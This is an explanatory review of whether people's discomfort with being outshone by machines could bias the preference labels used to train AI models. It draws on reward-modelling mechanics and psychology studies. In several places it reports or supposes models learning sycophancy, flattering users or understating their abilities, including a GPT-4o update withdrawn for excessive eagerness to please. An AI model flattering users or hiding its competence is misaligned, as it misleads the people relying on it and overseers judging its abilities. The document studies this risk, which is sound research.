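# Does human discomfort with superior machine competence bias preference data for AI training?

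## How human comparisons train a model, and what bias is suspected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. Developers use many such choices to build a scoring program, then train the model to write answers that score highly. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude both use human preferences this way.

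Anything that regularly influences people's choices between answers can end up affecting the model's behaviour. One suspected influence is wounded pride. As models come to know more than the people judging them, good answers will more often reveal a reader's mistakes or ignorance, and readers may rate those answers lower as a result. A model trained on their choices might then learn to flatter people or understate its abilities. No published experiment appears to have isolated this effect in the labelling of training data, so the evidence for and against it comes from research on related questions.

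### From a choice to a score

Developers use human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can recognise one. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the panes in medieval windows are thicker at the bottom, and adds that it must be because glass is a liquid that flows very slowly. This common belief is false. Answer A explains that glass does not flow measurably at room temperature, and that medieval glassmakers produced uneven sheets, which glaziers often set with the thick edge at the bottom. Answer B agrees that the glass has crept downwards over the centuries and explains how. A rater, a person whose judgments of AI answers developers use in training, reads both and picks one. The recorded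 choice is called a preference label.

A label is only a relative judgment. Lambert points out that a model can learn from the choice even when both answers are right or both are wrong. Many labelling screens let raters mark how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred.

The labels go into a reward model, a program that gives any answer a single number as its score. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small final layer that outputs the number. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

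P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1 and A has a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance.

The training program fits the reward model by adjusting its scores until these probabilities match what raters chose. For each label, it computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winning answer. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and the unexpected choice changes the scores more. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the adjustments that widen the gap and those that narrow it cancel out when the gap is 1.

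The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a dislike that applies equally to both answers has no effect. Raters who resent being corrected can therefore shift the scores for correction only through mixed pairs, in which one answer has the feature under study (here, correcting the user) and the other lacks it. The answers to the window question form such a pair.

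The formula also has no term for the reason behind a choice. A rater might pick B because A looks false, because B is pleasanter to read, or because A made them feel foolish, and the label would be the same. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that a reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty and tone, but also the rater's psychology, their culture and the interface they used. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports that reward models can pick up imperfections in human preferences, but that other factors also shape how the trained models behave.

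Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using its reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight on each affects the result. A reward model can score responses that no person has read, so a slant in the labels can affect training well beyond the pairs that raters saw, though this doesn't show how much training enlarges the slant.

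### Who supplies the labels

Much of the labelling is paid work. Anthropic reports in the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 that it hires crowd workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Labs also hire specialists. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. The people who take such jobs include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

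Some of these workers never choose between two answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a former content marketer. On Katya's first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. According to the article, AI companies began paying for such checklists after finding that chatbots trained on simple ratings sounded clever but weren't reliable enough. In mathematics and some other fields, developers can use a program instead of a rater to check answers. They also use AI models as judges. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so nobody outside the labs can say how much a quirk of human raters would affect those models.

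Ordinary users also supply judgments, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers. OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. The data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models came partly from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in, according to a company description quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic (2026) says the training mix for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback and data that users have explicitly permitted for training.

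In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot users do this, and so do some paid workers. On Project Marlin, which the data company Snorkel ran for Anthropic, people with software engineering backgrounds earned $280 a task for writing prompts and then choosing between code from two models, according to Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026).

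Other raters judge responses to a stranger's prompts. In her next Mercor job, Katya assessed conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Similarly, three annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) saw another user's profile, a prompt and two answers.

The difference matters because a rater who asked the window question learns from answer A that they were wrong, while a rater judging a stranger's question will feel caught out only if they privately shared the mistake. Lambert, crediting OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should label the answers at all. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view when accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. Splitting the two jobs makes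 multi-turn labelling very awkward, because somebody must choose an answer before the prompt writer can write the next message.

Preference labels are noisy, whoever supplies them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Raters also disagree with one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, using workers from the recruitment platform Prolific, and found that the pattern of ratings varied substantially from one answer to the next. A small but consistent bias could go unnoticed in data this noisy, and it would not average out over thousands of labels as random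 errors tend to.

### What the suspicion claims

The everyday suspicion is that people dislike being shown up by a machine. This conflates three things an answer can do: contradict the rater, expose the rater's ignorance, and display great competence.

An answer contradicts a rater when it conflicts with something the rater believes. Answer A contradicts anyone who thinks that glass flows. Being contradicted doesn't always embarrass the rater, however. For example, Answer B contradicts a glass chemist, who will conclude that B is wrong.

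An exposing answer shows the rater that they were wrong or did not know something, even if it doesn't contradict them. Someone who asks about the windows with no theory in mind learns from answer A that they did not know how medieval glassmakers worked, which is presumably why they asked. An exposing answer seems more likely to sting when the rater has just put an error in writing than when they simply didn't know something.

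An answer can display competence without exposing a mistake by the rater. For example, it might estimate the viscosity of medieval glass at room temperature and calculate how long a pane would take to sag by the width of a hair. A rater who already knew that glass does not flow would have no belief to correct, but may still feel outclassed, or may equally be delighted.

These distinctions affect what a model would learn. If raters punished contradiction, training would favour agreement with their errors. If they punished displays of competence, training would favour answers plainer than the model could give, even on questions where the rater had made no mistake.

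The most specific testable form of the wounded-pride hypothesis predicts that, among answers equal in accuracy, clarity and tone, raters will choose those that expose their own limitations less often because such answers cause self-threat. Self-threat is a blow to a person's view of their own ability or worth.

Two answers that raters value equally should each win half the time. Suppose the exposing one wins only 45 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would score it about 0.2 lower. If the same penalty applied to answer A in the window question, and A would otherwise have led B by 1, its lead would shrink to 0.8 and it would win 69% of the time instead of 73%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the penalty for exposure simply subtracts from an answer's other merits. But a shift of four percentage points would be easy to miss by reading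 through labels.

The requirement that the answers be equal is hard to meet. A and B don't meet it because A is true and B is false, so the choice between them cannot by itself isolate the effect of hurt. Corrections are also often brusque, and a rater may mark down "that is a myth" for its tone. A better-matched pair is hard to write for this question, because almost any accurate answer will let the rater notice the mistake.

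The hypothesis fails if raters choose answers that expose their shortcomings as often as matched answers that don't. It also fails if they choose the exposing answers less often for some reason other than feeling hurt, for instance if raters who don't feel hurt reject them as often as those who do.

Two main rival accounts describe how raters respond to such answers. Under disbelief, the rater rejects answer A because it conflicts with what they already believe, which doesn't require hurt feelings. Under deference, a rater who cannot check an answer accepts it because its source seems to know more. Deference would help impressive answers win and could hide a penalty for exposure.

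Disbelief is the harder of these to rule out, because it can produce the same label as hurt. A rater who is stung by answer A must at least half accept that glass does not flow, while a rater who is sure that A is wrong has nothing to be embarrassed about. Counting rejected corrections therefore cannot separate the two explanations. Knowing what each rater believed after reading would help a great deal, but some doubt would remain, since a person may refuse to believe a correction because accepting it would be embarrassing.

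## Distrust of machine advice, and why most of it cancels between two machine answers

A rater might also reject answer A because a machine wrote it, which has little to do with glass. In many settings, psychologists have documented algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good. But a machine wrote answer B too, so a general dislike of machines gives the rater no reason to pick one over the other. This research is therefore weaker evidence that preference labels are biased against capable machines than it first seems.

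### Giving up on a forecaster that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five studies of it. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real past students had performed, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model predicted the same students' percentiles from the same information.

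The researchers first split participants at random into four groups for a practice stage of 15 forecasts. One group made forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw only the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

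Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on their own forecasts. Yet people who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly double the model's. In a large version of that study, even among participants who expected the model to make more perfect predictions than they would, 55% bet on it if they had seen it forecast, compared with 63% if they had not.

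Participants forgave human errors more easily than the model's. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who skipped the practice stage of the first study and 2.49 among those who watched only the model. Seeing a human forecaster's errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this.

Hurt pride can't be the whole explanation. People who watched the model alone had made no practice forecasts for it to beat, yet their confidence fell about as far as that of people who saw its forecasts next to their own. The drop also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace. Participants did seem readier to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, but this is weak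 evidence because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

### Preferring the machine's advice

People who have not watched a machine fail often favour its advice. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants.

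The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and revises to 153 has moved half the way to the advice, for a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Participants also gave the algorithm more weight when they predicted the chart positions of songs, and even whether one stranger would find another attractive. When 119 academic researchers guessed the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected participants to give more weight to people.

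The preference weakened when participants could rely on themselves. When they chose which forecast would determine their bonus, 88% picked an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% picked it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), while participants had more confidence in themselves than in a fellow participant. Overconfidence therefore explains the gap better than distrust of the algorithm.

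Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 people from an online labour market. Both groups estimated the weight in the photograph and forecast events such as Britain's formal notice to leave the European Union. The online participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals largely ignored both. As a result, when the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the online participants did.

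Specialist raters may likewise hold their first opinions more firmly than crowd workers do. They would then mark down an answer that contradicts them, whether a human or a machine wrote it. This is closer to disbelief than to a dislike of machines, and specialists will often be right to keep their opinions.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model's results either preferred it to a human or were indifferent, and aversion began after people saw errors.

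### When people lean each way

Qin and colleagues (2025) later proposed, in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, that people prefer AI for a given task only if they think that AI is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't require treating them as an individual. They tested this by pooling the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that it covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 participants.

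The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports average effects for tasks split at the median on each condition. The effects are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people preferred AI.

| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for personal treatment | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | +0.20 |
| Higher | Higher | −0.36 |
| Lower | Higher | −0.40 |
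| Lower | Lower | −0.70 |

The averages fit the theory, though individual studies varied widely around them. The samples behind these four averages add up to about 38,000 people. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports 82,000 "reactions", which may count some people more than once.

On this account, a rater could favour machine advice for a question about window glass and resist it for a question about a dying parent. But both answers to a prompt concern the same task, so the attitude applies to both. It can affect the choice if one answer uses the details the user gave and the other is generic. The rater may then choose the more personal answer, which is usually what a developer would want.

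Another meta-analysis compares people who only look at advice with people who must decide whether to take it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, those who must decide generally prefer human advice, while those who only look show no significant preference between human and AI content. The preference for human advice is also weaker when the decision has little personal relevance.

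A paid rater who judges answers to a stranger's prompt is an onlooker, so they should show little aversion of this kind. A chatbot user who asks about their own rash has a personal stake in the answer, because they have to decide whether to see a doctor. Author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, covers both situations, because a paid worker may invent a question about a rash they don't have.

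Aversion also seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, collected 440 effects from 172 studies. Their online results, *Descriptive Statistics*, show a modest average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The average was 0.42 in work from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in work from 2020 onwards. The newest publications in the collection date from 2023, so it provides little evidence about how people regard current models.

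The breakdown by performance is more relevant to the wounded-pride hypothesis. Aversion was 0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human, 0.23 where the two were equal, and 0.11 where the AI was better, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If people mainly disliked machines for being superior, aversion should be highest where the AI was better. But only 35 of the 440 effects involved a superior AI, and the human in these studies was usually an expert rather than the participant. People may feel quite differently when a machine outperforms them personally.

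### Overriding a machine to look skilled

A person can also reject good machine advice without disliking machines. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) builds a mathematical model of a worker who overrides an algorithm to impress a manager.

The worker must predict which of two outcomes will happen. The worker has a private hunch and also sees an algorithm's prediction, which the manager sees too. Highly skilled workers' hunches are more accurate than the algorithm, and low-skill workers' hunches are less accurate. Workers know their own skill, but the manager doesn't. After the worker forecasts, everyone learns the outcome, and the manager revises their estimate of the worker's skill. The worker cares only about that estimate.

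The firm would like low-skill workers to copy the algorithm and skilled workers to follow their hunches. Weitzner shows that this arrangement always breaks down. As an invented example, suppose that low-skill hunches are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 75% and skilled hunches 90%, and that half of all workers are skilled. If everyone did what the firm wanted, only skilled workers would ever contradict the algorithm, so one override would convince the manager that a worker was skilled. Skilled workers would agree with the algorithm 70% of the time and low-skill workers always would, so a worker who agreed would have on average a 41% chance of being skilled. Every low-skill worker would then want to override the algorithm to look skilled.

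Weitzner finds an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by changing, in which low-skill workers sometimes override the algorithm when their hunch disagrees with it, even though they know the algorithm is more likely to be right. Without an algorithm, the manager can judge workers only by their accuracy, so workers do best by reporting honestly.

Data companies may check raters' work and drop those who do badly, so the worry about reputation is realistic. But the model does not fit ordinary preference labelling well. It applies only if the manager sees a machine recommendation that the worker can follow or reject, and later learns the truth. A rater who chooses between two machine answers sides with a machine either way, and for many prompts no later event settles which answer was better.

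The fit would be closer if the labelling screen showed an AI judge's verdict and the company later checked labels against an expert's. A rater who always agreed with the AI judge would look easy to replace, so raters might sometimes disagree with it to seem worth keeping. This would bias labels against the answers the AI judge favoured, which would include exposing answers only if the judge tended to favour them.

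*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies a similar situation. The experimenter hired 450 freelancers with data annotation experience to sort images with AI recommendations. An HR specialist would evaluate their work, and the best performers could win better-paid contracts. The experimenter randomly varied whether the evaluator could see how much each worker relied on the AI, and reports evidence that workers' concern about how others see them affects how they use it. The experiment supports Weitzner's general idea but doesn't show that it applies to preference labelling, because the workers sorted images rather than comparing answers.

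Author-coupled labelling creates a different reputational risk. A paid worker who writes the window question and then chooses answer A leaves a record of having been wrong about glass. A worker who expects a reviewer to read that record might choose B instead. But a reviewer who knows the facts would think even less of a worker who chose B, so monitoring could discourage the bias as easily as encourage it.

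### Why a fixed dislike drops out

Suppose a rater values each answer at its quality, q, minus a fixed amount d for having come from a machine:

u(A) = q(A) − d

u(B) = q(B) − d

The rater's choice depends on the difference between the two:

u(A) − u(B) = q(A) − q(B)

A rater's dislike of machines cancels out, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same odds whether the rater likes machines or hates them. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis with Qin, suggests in MIT's account that people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. A laid-off writer who now rates answers for a living may well resent the machine, but that resentment lowers the scores of both answers equally.

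Now add a penalty, c, for exposing the rater's mistake, which only answer A does. The difference becomes:

u(A) − u(B) = q(A) − q(B) − c

This penalty does not cancel between two machine answers, because it depends on what each answer says. Even strong evidence about d therefore does not establish the size of c. Someone could dislike machines intensely but accept their corrections without resentment, or enjoy using machines but resent being corrected by them.

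Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list several causes of aversion. Most belong in d, including a wish to stay in control, unease at being judged by an algorithm, a belief that human experts have special knowledge, and ignorance of why algorithms work well. Each of these concerns the source and would apply to any machine answer.

Another cause on their list is that people react more strongly to a machine's error than to a human's, as Dietvorst and colleagues found. This reaction does not cancel, because one answer may contain an error and the other may not. It could improve the labels by making raters stricter about real mistakes. But Dietvorst's participants saw the true results, while a rater often has to decide what counts as a mistake. A rater who is sure that glass flows will see answer A as a machine's error, and may punish it more heavily than if a person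 had written it. Disbelief would still be the cause, but the rater's attitude to machines would add to its effect.

Distrust needs separate treatment from dislike because it affects what the rater believes. Consider a rater who is 80% sure that glass flows and sees two machine answers, A and B, that disagree about it. If the rater considers them equally reliable, the answers cancel out and the rater remains 80% sure, however often they think machine answers are right. The choice then depends on the rater's prior belief and on how convincing A's explanation is.

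Trust matters again if only one answer takes a position. Suppose B describes how glaziers fitted the panes and doesn't mention whether glass flows. By Bayes' rule, a rater who thinks machines are right 90% of the time on such questions would be only 31% sure that glass flows after reading A. A rater who thinks machines are right 60% of the time would still be 73% sure, and would probably think A was wrong. General distrust can therefore count against a correction when the other answer avoids the subject.

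### Where dislike of machines still counts

Distrust of machine advice cancels out only when the same person judges two machine answers to the same prompt. Developers also collect feedback that does not meet these conditions.

When a user gives a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is no second machine answer to cancel the user's dislike of machines. If the chance of a thumbs-up follows the same logistic curve, an answer worth 1 gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from a user with no dislike of machines and 62% of the time from a user whose dislike is 0.5. If all users shared the same dislike, it would do little harm, because it would lower every answer's score by the same amount. But users differ in their dislike and in what they ask about. If people who dislike machines asked most of the legal questions, and legal answers usually carried long warnings, a reward model could wrongly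 learn that people dislike warnings.

How much people dislike machine advice also depends on the setting. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found that changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best. One promising method was to tell people how many others had found the algorithm useful. A company could therefore raise its share of thumbs-up by redesigning a page, without improving the answers.

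The dislike also does not cancel in comparisons between human and machine writing, because d applies to only one side. With a d of 0.5, a machine answer would win 38% of the time against an equally good human answer. A reward model trained on such pairs might learn to favour whatever makes writing sound human.

The size of this effect seems to depend on whether raters know the source. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false. Without labels, both experts and non-experts struggled to tell human from AI writing and often rated the two as similar in quality. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) likewise said they strongly preferred online comments labelled as written by a human, with or without AI help.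 They ranked comments with no stated source last, which suggests they also cared about disclosure.

Raters may suspect that a machine wrote an answer and still prefer it. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from online platforms. They judged the standard AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. Annotators may have disliked the machine style and chosen the answers for other merits, so the result doesn't rule out a penalty for that style. They also made both judgments on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other.

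Finally, people who dislike machines can stop using them. Dietvorst and colleagues measured something close to this, since their participants decided whether to rely on the model at all. A user who quits a chatbot for good after an unwelcome correction provides no more labels, and the users who remain are likely to be more tolerant of machines and perhaps of correction too. Their labels would then understate both d and c. A developer who compared versions of a model by how many users came back would detect some of the reaction that the labels miss, but could not tell from the count whether people left because a machine corrected them, because they thought the machine was wrong, or because they had never much liked talking to a machine.

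## Whether being outperformed by a machine threatens self-esteem

A penalty on answers that expose a rater's lesser competence would not cancel out when the rater compares two machine answers, but the wounded-pride hypothesis also requires that such exposure hurts the rater's self-esteem. Psychologists have long studied how people react to being outperformed by other people, and some have now run similar studies with machines. Their experiments suggest that losing to a machine can hurt self-esteem, though often less than losing to a person. None of these experiments collected preference labels.

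### When someone else's success hurts

The psychologist Abraham Tesser set out the influential self-evaluation maintenance model in 1988. It assumes that people want to think well of themselves, and that another person's success can help or hurt their self-image. Through comparison, we look worse beside someone who did better. Through reflection, we share some of the credit, as a parent does when their child performs well at a school concert. Both effects are stronger when the other person is close to us. Comparison tends to outweigh reflection when the domain matters to our view of ourselves, and the reverse tends to hold when it doesn't.

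An amateur violinist who cares about playing well is hurt when a friend plays better. If the same friend wins a baking contest and the violinist has no interest in baking, the violinist can simply be proud. A brilliant violinist in a distant city is not close enough to have much effect either way. Closeness includes similarity as well as affection, because a fellow student with the same teacher shows what the violinist might have achieved.

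Locke (2011), in *Interpersonal Moderators of the Effects of Upward Comparisons on Ability Judgments*, describes a later extension of the model, which predicts that the threat is greatest when the other person is only moderately close, because couples often take pride in each other's successes. Locke asked 131 students to fill in a record whenever they noticed that someone had outdone them, up to ten times each. As expected, they saw the smallest gap between their own ability and the other person's when that person was moderately close, such as an ordinary friend or coworker. Yet their feelings about being outdone were on average more positive than negative.

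### What the model predicts for a machine

On this account, losing to a chatbot should hurt only mildly. A chatbot did not have the same schooling or years of practice as the user, so the user can infer little from its success about what they could have done. Similarly, a person learns almost nothing about their mathematical talent from losing to a calculator at long division. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, a study of journalism and communication students, likewise treats the effect of a comparison as depending on how much people think they can learn about themselves from it.

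The threat also depends on the working relationship. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on coworkers who use AI, draws on Tesser's model to argue that a high performer can reflect well on us when our interests align but threatens us when we compete. A chatbot that answers a user's question is helping them, so they may enjoy its competence. A paid rater who expects the model to take their job has more reason to see it as a competitor.

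The domain will matter more to some raters than to others. Suppose a museum guide who has told visitors for years that glass flows reads answer A, the accurate answer to the window question. The guide's self-respect rests partly on knowing such things, so the model predicts that the answer will hurt the guide more than it would hurt a tourist who asked out of curiosity. Specialist raters are in a similar position. A lawyer whom a lab pays for legal expertise may feel that an unfamiliar but decisive precedent calls that expertise into question.

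But specialists should also make fewer mistakes in their own field, so answers will expose them less often. They can also better judge when an answer is wrong, and a wrong answer gives them no reason to feel hurt. The theory therefore predicts a larger penalty each time an answer exposes a specialist, but not necessarily more bias across all of a specialist's labels. The overall bias would depend on how often an AI's answer contains something the specialist doesn't know, which should happen more as AI improves.

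### How people protect themselves

A rater who feels hurt by an answer that exposes their limits will not necessarily mark it down. People have several ways to protect their self-esteem after being outperformed, and some of these would leave the label unchanged or even favour that answer.

People who are outperformed may decide that the winner is exceptional. Locke recounts a 1997 experiment in which Alicke and colleagues had someone who was secretly working with them outscore participants on a test of perceptual intelligence. Participants then rated that person's perceptual intelligence higher than onlookers did. The researchers called this the genius effect. If the winner is a genius, the losers can still believe that they are above average.

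The effect may require some confidence. Locke cites later work by Lassiter and colleagues in which people who lost in a domain where they considered themselves untalented rated the winner's ability lower than observers did.

People can easily regard a machine as a genius. The museum guide might think that a system trained on a vast library was bound to know more about medieval glass. If raters extended this generosity to the machine's answer, they would choose A more often, which is the opposite of what the wounded-pride hypothesis predicts. This generosity should also be most common among raters who are confident in their field, the same people who should be hurt most under Tesser's model.

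*Shifting Social Identities as a Strategy for Deflecting Threatening Social Comparisons* reports three studies which suggest that people who do worse than someone else may stress a part of their identity that the other person doesn't share, which makes the comparison seem less relevant. People outperformed by a machine can do this by focusing on being human, without rating its answer lower.

Discomfort with a machine's superior competence would bias preference data only if raters belittled the machine instead. Students in Locke's study sometimes belittled people who outperformed them. In 18.9% of their records, they ranked their own ability above that of the person who had just done better, and they tended to report more dislike and rivalry in these cases. They also rated people they disliked as less able.

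A general dislike of machines could therefore affect labels indirectly. When both answers come from machines, the dislike applies equally to each and doesn't directly favor either, but it might make a rater slower to admit that one of the answers outperformed them. Locke's evidence is only correlational, though, and students may have disliked some people partly because they thought those people were overrated.

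### Evidence that machines can threaten people

*Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate* (Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 797 people were asked to imagine that they had played in a poker tournament. Each participant read about a human or AI counterpart that had played either about as well as they had or better. Participants then said how likely they would be to work with this counterpart on a task unrelated to poker.

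On average, participants preferred the AI to the person, whether or not it had outplayed them at poker. But they were less willing to work with an AI that had outplayed them than with one that had matched them, and they trusted it less. This is surprising because skill at poker should, if anything, be a mild sign of ability at other things.

*Do I want to work with this AI?* (Asbach, 2024) attributes the lower willingness to work with the AI to lower trust in its benevolence and integrity, and partly to lower trust in its competence. In HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), co-author Lorenz Graf-Vlachy explains the result using Tesser's model, in which people who feel inferior may experience envy or self-doubt and protect themselves by withdrawing from whoever outdid them.

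Another explanation is that good poker players bluff, so participants might reasonably have thought that an AI that won was good at deceiving people. This could lower their trust in its benevolence and integrity without hurting their pride. It doesn't easily explain why they also thought the winning AI was less competent, which looks more like belittling. Asbach tested trust rather than hurt pride as the explanation, so the experiment supports the idea of a threat only indirectly.

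Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, measured self-threat directly, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They asked 761 working adults in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the participant asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unasked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague named Taylor. Higher scores in the table mean more self-threat and more willingness to accept the help.

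| Kind of help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from the colleague | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Requested from ChatGPT | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| Unrequested, from the colleague | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| Unrequested, from ChatGPT | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that people expect to return a colleague's favour, which makes asking less humbling, but cannot return a machine's. When the help was unrequested, the threat did not differ significantly between the two.

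Threat seems to explain only part of people's reluctance to accept the machine's help. In Harari and Amir's analysis, each point of self-threat was associated with a 0.42-point drop in willingness. If the same slope applies to the difference between helpers, the extra 0.54 points of threat from requesting ChatGPT's help would account for about 0.23 of the 0.81-point gap in willingness. Participants also reported threat and willingness one after the other, so a general wariness of AI could have affected both answers.

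Harari and Amir's other experiment, with 571 people, is more relevant to preference labels because every helper was an AI. Self-threat averaged 2.47 when participants had asked for help, 2.93 when the AI offered it unprompted, and 2.84 when the AI drafted the presentation without asking. Offering help and waiting for permission was not significantly less threatening than going ahead without it.

A correction is often a kind of unrequested help. The person who asked about the window panes did not ask anyone to check their theory about flowing glass, but Answer A corrects it. Harari and Amir's results suggest that this could hurt more than an answer to the question alone. But the helpers in their stories did not correct or outperform anyone, so although the experiments show that unrequested help can be threatening, they do not show that superior knowledge is.

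The same paper cites Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that unprompted AI support can lower people's sense of their own competence, particularly when the AI shows a high level of knowledge. This suggests that a display of competence might have this effect even when the machine doesn't point out a mistake.

Turel (2025), in *To learn or not learn from AI?*, studied what people remember after a machine criticises them. Turel ran four experiments with a total of 1,766 people, recording the plan before collecting the data (preregistration). The experiments varied whether feedback was positive or negative and whether it came from AI or from humans. Negative feedback from AI produced mnemic neglect, a tendency to remember unflattering information about oneself poorly. Anger and lowered self-esteem statistically accounted for at least part of this effect.

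This is some of the clearest evidence that a machine's criticism can hurt people. But the study compared praise with criticism, and a preference label usually involves neither. Answer A states that glass does not flow without criticizing the reader, although they may take it as criticism.

### Evidence that machines threaten less than people do

Turel's main finding, by contrast, is that people remembered new insights better after negative feedback from AI than after negative feedback from humans. The source made no difference when feedback was positive. Criticism from a machine may still hurt, but it seems to interfere with learning less than criticism from a person. Perhaps people find it easier to think about because they don't have to worry about being judged, but closer attention could also explain the better recall.

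Research on job loss suggests more directly that machines are less threatening than other people. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people how they would feel about new employees or robots taking over existing jobs. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports that 67% of participants preferred human replacements when they imagined others losing their jobs, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own.

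Granulo and colleagues found that people felt their self-worth was less threatened when a machine replaced them than when another person did, although they worried more about their economic future. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), people tend to compare themselves less with machines. Participants also felt less threatened by a human replacement who relied on technology such as AI than by one who didn't, perhaps because they could credit the technology with the newcomer's success.

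A laid-off writer who now rates chatbot answers may therefore fear for their income without feeling personally inferior. But a company can replace a worker with a robot because it is cheaper, even if it does the job no better. Someone who is told that they are wrong about glass will find it harder to blame something other than their own ability.

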